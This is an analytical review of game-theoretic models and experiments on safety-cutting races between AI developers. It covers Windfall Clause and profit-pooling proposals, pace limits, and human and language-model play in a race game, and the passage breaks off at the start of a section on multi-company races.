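Developers are also competing over the gains from AI. If the winner takes nearly everything, its rivals have a strong reason to cut corners. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes one way to share the gains. AI companies would promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. They would make this promise before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, not to compensate the losing companies. The paper presents the proposal as a way to stimulate debate and says that it is not "bullet-proof".

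*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether this promise would also make the race safer. It starts from a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which safety slows a company down. Each company has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and seeing a rival win is worth 1 − e. Enmity, e, is 1 if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster and 0 if it is as good as winning.

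Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The leader can then stay ahead with safety up to Δ higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up goes on cutting its safety until winning at level s is worth no more than losing to a leader at level s + Δ:

$$s = (1-e)(s+\Delta), \qquad \text{so the leader's safety is } s+\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

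Now suppose the winner must donate a share τ of the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 1 − w dollars. Enmity falls to

$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

If the winner donates half and the companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents, e′ is 0.28. The leader's safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 per cent. The leader's average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

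The leader gains because the race was close and dangerous. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would already have been fully safe, and the same donation would only have lowered its payoff from 1 to 0.9. Bova and colleagues show that once companies know their positions, a clause that benefits the leader benefits the others too. The leader's consent is therefore the hardest to get. The researchers suggest a common commitment that takes effect only if every competitor signs, preferably before anyone knows who will lead.

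The result also depends on how much the companies value the donations. If they consider donated money worthless, w is 1, e′ equals e and the clause changes nothing. The donation makes winning less attractive, but it also leaves the companies with less to lose in a disaster.

### Sharing the winnings with rivals

Companies could pay part of the prize to one another instead. They could pool their profits and divide them, or each could own shares in its rivals. Suppose three equally strong companies compete for a profit of 90 that only one of them will earn:

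| Arrangement | Winner gets | Each rival gets | Gap | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 90 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Winner donates half | 45 | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| Companies pool half and divide it equally | 60 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Each company owns 20% of each rival | 54 | 18 | 36 | 30 |

Donating and pooling both halve the gap between winning and losing. But with pooling, each company still has 30 at stake on average, so it has as much reason as before to avoid a disaster. Donating halves that average stake too, unless the companies care about the causes that receive the money.

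The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate how much this might matter. Three identical AI companies compete for a prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds. The paper doesn't consider profit pooling, but pooling half the prize would halve the gain from a small head start. That should have much the same effect as making the prize depend half as strongly on arrival dates, which in Gan's calculations lowers the share of computing power each company spends on making its models more capable from 50 to 8 per cent. The transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists then takes 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and 75 per cent from a published scenario, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are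 not a forecast.

Cross-held shares could go further than a pool that covers only the prize. A company that owned an equal share of every developer, including itself, would lose as much from harming its rivals as from harming itself. In Gan's model, it would choose the pace best for the whole industry. Real holdings are far from equal. According to court filings reported in 2025, Google, which develops rival models, owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights.

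Companies could also share access to the technology. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for the industry. He notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the publications too. Blomquist and colleagues point out that even safety research can advance capabilities, so sharing it may spread dangerous abilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for coordinating on safety research to make the race less intense. This could reduce what each company spends on safety, but it would not reduce the reward for winning.

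Little recent work develops these ideas in detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists benefit sharing and windfall allocation between companies as possible ways to weaken winner-takes-all competition, but only as part of a research question.

### Would the winner pay, and would the public lose?

The winner of an AI race might be too powerful for anyone to enforce its promise to share the gains. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might even be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They find that companies would rarely want to leave a Windfall Clause, but this applies during the race, when the clause still makes a disaster less likely. Once the winner has the money, paying no longer makes it any safer. It could also keep its reported profits low by spending the money on data centres or by taking its gains as market power. Cross-held shares are somewhat more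 robust because rivals own them before the race ends, although the winner could try to dilute them.

Sharing profits also gives companies less reason to compete on price and quality, which is why antitrust law restricts it. Even indirect links between rivals may weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that US airline tickets cost 3 to 7 per cent more because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute this. Profit sharing that makes companies less eager to race could therefore also reduce their incentive to serve customers well. A Windfall Clause carries less of this risk, because the companies don't profit from one another's success.

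A third objection is that pooling could entrench today's leaders. They would share an interest in keeping newcomers out, since a newcomer that won the race would owe them nothing. Admitting newcomers to the pool would solve this problem, but it would also attract companies that hoped to live off the others' profits. A risk limit based on equal percentage cuts similarly preserves existing positions, because it gives the largest allowance to whichever company was taking the most risk when the agreement began.

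### Who gives up most under a common pace limit

Whether the leader or the laggards sacrifice more depends on the form of the limit. In Gan's model, if the leader would arrive L months before two level rivals, its chance of winning the prize is

$$p = \frac{e^{0.075L}}{e^{0.075L}+2}$$

With a one-year lead, this is 55 per cent. The table applies the formula to three kinds of limit, assuming the companies are otherwise identical and would progress steadily.

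| Common limit | Leader arrives ahead by | Leader's chance | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 55% | 22% |
| Everyone loses the same number of months | 12 months | 55% | 22% |
| Everyone works at half speed | 24 months | 75% | 12% |
| Everyone waits at a capability ceiling until the rivals catch up | 0 months | 33% | 33% |

Delaying every developer by the same amount of time doesn't reduce anyone's odds of finishing first. If they all work at half speed, those behind are worse off because they need twice as long to close the gap. A shared ceiling hurts the leader, which has to wait while the others catch up. Proposals for a "pause" can mean any of these, so companies that support one in principle may have different versions in mind.

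The result depends heavily on the assumption that the companies are otherwise identical. A leader with more customers may lose more revenue during a delay, but a laggard with little cash may not survive a long one. The formula also assumes that the lead in months matters. If the gap in capability matters instead, half speed preserves the leader's advantage without increasing it. Limits that hurt laggards might also be harder to enforce, since falling behind drove unsafe development in an idealised experiment (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

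Sharing the gains could make a ceiling more acceptable to the leader. In the example, the leader gives up 22 percentage points of its chance of winning, and each rival gains 11. If the companies guaranteed the leader 22 per cent of the prize and gave the rest to the winner, the leader would still get only about 48 per cent on average, because whenever it won, the guarantee would come out of its own winnings. Restoring its original 55 per cent would take a guarantee of about a third of the prize, with each company having an equal chance at the other two thirds. The rivals would then be no worse off than before the agreement, and everyone would benefit from the lower risk. But the leader would be giving up an advantage now in return for a promise that a more powerful company might later refuse to keep.

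## Is an AI race the kind of problem a shared target can solve?

An AI developer might win by finishing first, which no player in the fishery and climate games could do. If the first company to build a very capable system takes most of the profits, a company that holds back may lose them to a rival. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) contrast this race with models of climate change, which are mainly about whether people will make a personal sacrifice towards a collective target.

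An AI race also differs from the threshold games because one company's model might be enough to cause disaster, whereas in the games disaster struck when the group's total fell short. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 41 per cent.

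There is little data on real AI races, so most work on this question relies on theoretical models. These models do not explicitly include shared targets, but a shared target could change some of the quantities in them.

### How much a company minds losing

One such quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. It comes from the model behind the Windfall Clause calculation in the previous section, where a team can improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level, s, but this raises the risk of disaster.

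Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out what happens when the teams don't know who is ahead. Each of n teams draws its capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ.
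- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster, so it loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{so the risk of disaster is } 1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies this formula, and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, to five teams with μ = 1.

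| Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no information about capabilities, the risk is zero instead of 60 per cent.

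Low enmity is the closest thing in this model to a shared goal, and Armstrong and colleagues list "agreeing to common aims" among the ways to reduce it, along with building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. Every team in the model already wants to avoid a disaster, yet at an enmity of 1 the risk is still at least 80 per cent, so jointly declaring that aim would change nothing. To reduce the risk, the companies would have to care less about which of them wins, as they might if they owned shares in one another or trusted a rival to use the technology well.

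The model also implies that openness about capabilities can make a race less safe. The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that learns it has a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a more mixed conclusion for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Rivals who learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead almost settles who wins. Both results concern information about capabilities, so a company that discloses how much it spends on safeguards may still reassure its rivals, as Askell and colleagues hoped.

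### A race of 100 steps

The Armstrong model has a single decision and a single prize. Real AI companies also sell products along the way and can watch what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both features in a race game.

Two players need W rounds of development to reach a prize B. A player who follows safety precautions pays c in each round and moves at speed 1. A player who ignores them pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, so she needs only W/s rounds. In every round the players also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The full model includes a chance that unsafe players are found out and lose that round's income. Without it, the payoffs in a single round are as follows, with the values for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5:

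| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Play unsafe** | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

These amounts are small beside the prize. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round to a player who wins it at the safe speed and 150 per round to one who wins it at the unsafe speed. Players who finish together split it. A player who was unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, the chance of a disaster. If p is 0.5, the average payoffs per round over the whole race are:

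| Outcome | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe player facing an unsafe one | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe player facing a safe one | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 76.2 |
| Both unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players prefer mutual safety (51 each) to both being unsafe (38.5 each), but each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. The cost of safety measures contributes little to the dilemma. If they were free, each player would get 52 from mutual safety, and a lone defector would still get 76.2. Subsidies for safety work would therefore do little to change the players' incentives here unless they also made safe development faster.

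### When unsafe play spreads

The result depends on p. If we ignore the small payments in each round and count only the prize, mutual safety is better for the players than mutual recklessness when B/2W is more than (1 − p)sB/2W, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s.

Whether players will in fact be safe is a separate matter. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who compete in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. In such a population, unsafe play tends to take over if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe player expects (1 − p)sB/W, and against an unsafe one half of that. A safe player expects B/2W against a safe opponent and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Comparing the two totals shows that unsafe play spreads if 3s(1 − p) is more than 1. The players therefore end up unsafe, although they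 would all be better off safe, when

$$1-\frac{1}{s} \;<\; p \;<\; 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

For s = 1.5, this zone runs from about 0.33 to 0.78. Putting different values of p into the payoff formulas shows that it contains two different problems:

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both safe | Lone defector | Both unsafe | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | None for the players, who are better off unsafe |
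| 0.5 | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 51 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Coordination problem |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Coordination problem that tends to resolve itself |

When p is 0.7, a player who is confident that her rival will be safe does best to be safe too. She cuts corners only because she fears getting 0.6 while the rival takes the prize. The problem changes at a p of about 0.67. Above that value, an agreement might work simply by making each player confident that the other will be safe. Below it, the agreement has to change the payoffs, because even complete confidence isn't enough.

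More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the upper limit of the zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because there is a greater chance that at least one team is unsafe and wins. Han and colleagues also tested reciprocity by adding players who start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Such players sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but they hardly change the result in a short race for a large prize, because the unsafe player is already ahead by the time they respond. This makes it less likely that conditional cooperators among the companies could hold one another to safe behavior, and the researchers went on to study rewards and punishments instead.

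The problem is somewhat less severe when companies compete in an uneven network, where a few face many rivals and most face only a few. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe play in such networks. It's unclear how much this helps with frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

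### What the race game leaves out

The lower limit of 0.33 is questionable because it implies that a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster is fine. The model produces this result for two reasons.

The model counts only the players' payoffs. In the basic version, the unsafe player loses her winnings in a disaster and no one else is harmed. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which her rival suffers too, and the zone stayed the same, because a safe player who has lost the race has only her 0.6 to lose. The public could lose much more. At p = 0.2, the two players together gain by being unsafe, but that gain would disappear if outsiders also lost about 7,100 units in a disaster, which is less than the value of the prize.

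The other reason is that the model uses average payoffs per round, so a player who finishes 1.5 times as fast gets a prize that counts for 1.5 times as much. If players cared about their total payoff instead, a fast win would be worth no more than a slow one, and any noticeable chance of disaster would make mutual safety better.

The length of the race also matters. If the prize is a million rounds away, it is worth almost nothing per round, and the players compete mainly for current sales. Safe players then usually prevail, and when the risk is low, more risk-taking would even be desirable in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know which kind of race they are facing. AI companies seem to be in both kinds at once, since they earn revenue from each new model while hoping for a much larger prize.

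Finally, the players in the model copy the more successful members of a large population, which is an odd way to represent three or four companies with lawyers and strategists. The upper limit of 0.78 depends on this assumption, but the payoff tables do not.

### If the players split everything

A shared target can be a payment rule, and the simplest would have the two players pool their earnings and divide them equally. Han and colleagues didn't study this rule, but its effect is easy to calculate from their payoffs. With p = 0.5, a lone defector and her safe rival earn 76.2 + 0.6 = 76.8 between them, or 38.4 each.

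| Outcome | Each keeps her own payoff | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 each | 51 each |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0.6 and 76.2 | 38.4 each |
| Both unsafe | 38.5 each | 38.5 each |

Defecting from mutual safety now lowers a player's payoff from 51 to 38.4, which removes the temptation to defect. Players could also remove it by pooling only part of their payoffs, as long as that part is more than two thirds.

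But both players being unsafe is still an equilibrium, though barely. A player whose rival is unsafe gets 38.5 by being unsafe too and 38.4 by being safe. The rival will win the prize and run the risk of disaster whatever she does, so her precautions are mostly wasted. Sharing the payoffs removes the temptation to defect, but the players still have to coordinate.

Two players should find it easy to coordinate on safety. Compared with recklessness, safety gains a player 12.6 if her rival is also safe and loses her 0.1 if not, so she should choose it if she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that her rival will too. Mutual recklessness would also stop being an equilibrium if reckless players had a 50 per cent chance of being found out in each round, because safety would then yield 38.7 against a reckless rival and recklessness only 38.25.

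This would be harder with five players. In the five-team version of the game, again with an equal split and no detection, a player gains 4.9 by being safe if the other four are all safe, but loses between 0.11 and 0.14 if even one of them is not. If she treats the others' choices as independent, being safe is worthwhile only if she thinks each of them is at least 40 per cent likely to be safe. This is a milder form of the weakest-link problem, and it suggests that profit sharing among developers would work better if they could check one another's safety.

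### A commons without a prize

Some researchers do model AI development as a commons. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) ask why the dozens of published guidelines for ethical AI have had so little effect. Their model is a threshold game in which 100 AI researchers are divided into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. A researcher who follows a guideline gives up a fraction c of what she has. If enough members of her group follow it, the group is safe. If not, then with a perceived probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have. Researchers tend to copy those who do better, as in the race game.

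In this model, cooperation is more likely when it costs less, when groups are smaller, when fewer people have to take part, and when the product of r and m is larger. Because r and m affect cooperation only through their product, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything motivates people as much as the certainty of losing 10 per cent.

Group size matters because a selfish person gains from cooperating only if she tips the balance, which is less likely in a large group. Suppose half of a group must cooperate, each of the other members does so with a probability of one half, and failure would cost everyone half of what they have on average:

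| Group size | Chance that one person's choice is decisive | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that coordination efforts should start in small, decentralised groups, ask for little at first and be voluntary. They also warn against combining many proposals into one, since people then have to accept and fulfil all of it. This advice seems sensible for research ethics, and the finding about group size is encouraging for frontier developers because there are few of them.

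I̶t does not follow that developers should form several small agreements instead of one.

In this model, a group that fails harms only itself, so each group can protect its own members. A catastrophic AI system, however, would also harm people outside the group that built it. Two careful companies with their own pact would still be exposed to a third company's failure.

The model also has no prize for being first. A defector gains only by avoiding the cost of cooperating, so lowering that cost works very well. Lowering it has little effect in the race game, where the defector takes the prize.

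### Safer technology and more companies

Making the technology safer can backfire if people respond by taking more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They find that when the states hold back from the riskiest versions, efforts to make those versions safer reduce the overall risk less than expected and can even increase it.

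The race game shows how this could happen. When the probability p that unsafe play ends in disaster is 0.8, players tend to be safe, and there is no disaster. If better safeguards reduced p to 0.5, players would tend to be unsafe, and half of the races would end in disaster. A shared limit on total risk would address this directly, because companies could not offset the improvement by racing harder.

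Stafford and his colleagues also find that being behind is not always dangerous. A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. One that is highly hostile and fairly close cuts corners on safety, so the risk to both falls if it catches up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leader could sometimes share other technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

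*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms, rather than states, that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of the firms succeeds. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

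A firm can rationally join an AI race even if it thinks the danger of success outweighs the profits. Suppose two firms each value their own success at −1 for this reason, and the other's success at −3, because they would face the danger without the profits. Both would prefer that nobody succeeded, which is worth 0, but a firm that expects its rival to go ahead would rather succeed first. Firms in this position have good reason to want a binding agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices among the policies that can help in some environments, along with consolidation, limits on resources and cautious entry by the public sector.

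### Is AI development a commons dilemma at all?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that lessons from climate and fisheries don't carry over to AI because the winner may gain a decisive advantage. Overfishing destroys the stock, so the reward for it shrinks. Fishing countries also meet year after year, and everyone can see the damage. These pressures can eventually turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where each side wants to cooperate if the other does. An AI company's lead, by contrast, doesn't shrink with use and may even grow. The race might be over after one round, and a rival's safety failures are hard to see from outside.

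The best reply, from the same post, is that the prize may not be real. A company that wins by skimping on safety may lose control of what it has built. In the race game, this means p is high. If p is above about 0.67, a lone defector does worse than a cooperator, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem. The disagreement over what kind of game this is is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is and partly about how dangerous the companies believe it is. Suppose one company puts p at 0.7 and its rival puts it at 0.5. The first would cooperate if it could count on the second to do the same, but it can't, because the second expects to gain by defecting. Evidence about the danger would help only if it persuaded both companies.

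Another objection is that private and social interests in AI safety largely coincide, because the people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else and customers avoid products that fail. This is partly right, since players in the race game choose safety without any agreement once the danger is high enough. But with five teams, p must exceed 0.94 for that to happen, and even then each player considers only her own losses. A company that accepts a small risk of catastrophe for a large profit may be making a bet that is good for its shareholders but terrible for the public. A company can also be too cautious from the public's point of view, because it does not bear the harm to patients when it delays a useful medical system.

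The word "commons" fits an AI race loosely. Companies do not use up safety from AI catastrophe like a stock, as Blomquist and colleagues pointed out, and the herders in Hardin's pasture are not racing for first place. But the companies share the danger, which may give them a reason for restraint even without a contract. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. In one pattern of behaviour, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or the rival catches up. If the firms are tied and not too far beyond the safe level, both pause.

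A shared target could help such firms by marking where to stop. But the model also has an equilibrium in which both race, and it persists even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so better safety research alone would not move them out of it.

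## What do people and language models do in experimental AI races?

Two 2026 experiments used a version of the race game from the previous section. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race. Neither experiment tested a shared target, because neither gave the players a joint goal. But they are the closest thing to direct evidence on how players behave when the first to finish takes the prize.

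### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Software paired them with strangers, and each player played a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions for the race did not mention AI.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, because each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The earnings in each round were the same as in the theoretical game: 1 unit each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

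The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

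The table shows a player's average total earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Outcome | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe player facing a Safe one | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe player facing an Unsafe one | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With the 10 per cent cap, the players do slightly better if both are unsafe. With the higher caps, they do much better if both are safe, and neither gains by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. However, a player can gain by switching just once, which is enough to win against a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent cap, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent risk and yields about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

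### A higher penalty did not make players safer

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. They expected more safe play with a 90 per cent cap than with a 60 per cent cap, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one, but this pick did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

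After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a 10 per cent cap. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and a simple comparison of averages suggests that the difference from the other two versions is not due to chance alone. But they ran this version later and with a different mix of people. About 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent under the 60 per cent cap and 43 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer clear.

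This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence of greater danger will slow a race by itself. However, the players at risk stood to lose little more than £2, and people may consider the danger more carefully when they face a 90 per cent chance of losing a company.

### Copying a rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for other patterns. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are more likely to include chance findings.

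Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, this raises the chance to about 65 per cent. Conditional cooperators would behave in roughly the same way. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but the coefficient in the same regression (0.217) is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

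The result in the paper's title is weaker. For each step by which a player was ahead, the coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player one step behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than a player who was level. If the regression leaves out first-round choices, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.113). It also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the pattern after other rounds:

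| What happened in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of playing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.30 |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Only the player herself played Unsafe | +0.17 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.21 |

Falling behind thus went with Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just played Safe. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to do so again. This pattern is hard to interpret, partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

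The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, finds effects in the same directions, but the evidence is weaker. The coefficient is 0.282 for the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and −0.286 for race position (p = 0.064). It's hard to say which regression is better. Some pairs may have been more reckless for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate the copying in the first regression. But partners were strangers, so a pair's general level of unsafe play could itself result from copying.

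If players really do copy each other's unsafe choices, early choices in a race matter a lot, because one unsafe choice can lead to several more. A shared target could then help by preventing the first unsafe choice, even if it didn't change the prize.

### Four strategies and a lot of noise

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which each player follows one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players make the same choice every round. A Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe and then copies her rival's last move. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe player also copies her rival, but starts with Unsafe.

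As in the theoretical game, players in a simulated population tend to imitate those who earn more. If a player earns f<sub>B</sub> and meets someone who earns f<sub>A</sub>, she adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_A-f_B)}}$$

where β measures how strongly earnings influence imitation. Players also sometimes switch strategies at random. When β is high, Always Unsafe dominates with the 10 per cent cap, the strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies dominates with the 60 per cent cap, and Conditionally Safe dominates with the 90 per cent cap. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe choice.

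With a high β, the model predicts a far sharper response to risk than people showed. Pham and colleagues reconstructed it and got 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe play under the three caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01 to match the human data. At that value, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more copies them with a probability of 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they earn the same. A model with this much noise can reproduce the averages without explaining much about why people chose as they did. The strategies also represent who is ahead only roughly, so the fit is not evidence about how people respond to falling behind.

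A safe start does better in the model under the 90 per cent cap partly because the setback hits only winners, so a player can earn more by deliberately losing. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind for the whole race, faces no setback and earns 16.6 units on average. If she had played Unsafe from the start, she would have tied, with an expected payoff of only 6.8 units. A company that came second in a real AI race would have no such protection from a catastrophe caused by the winner.

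### Seven language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models, five of the seven are from their developers' smaller, cheaper lines. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception. Each model filled a player's role 60 times.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People, at 56 per cent, were near the middle. The models also responded to the cap in different ways:

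| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the cap, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. People's average choices changed much less, but individuals differed far more from one another than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequences of moves and found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

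GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it seems to have followed different rules. The researchers trained a statistical model on each population to predict the next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. A promise that works because each side responds to the other's restraint would have little effect on a player that ignores what its rival does.

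The models were also easy to steer. In a separate set of races, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-accepting raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human experiment, a person's own attitude to risk made almost no difference.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17 per cent. Larger models would probably do better. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before racing, and 27 of the 471 recruits failed it.

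### From two companies to five

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models:

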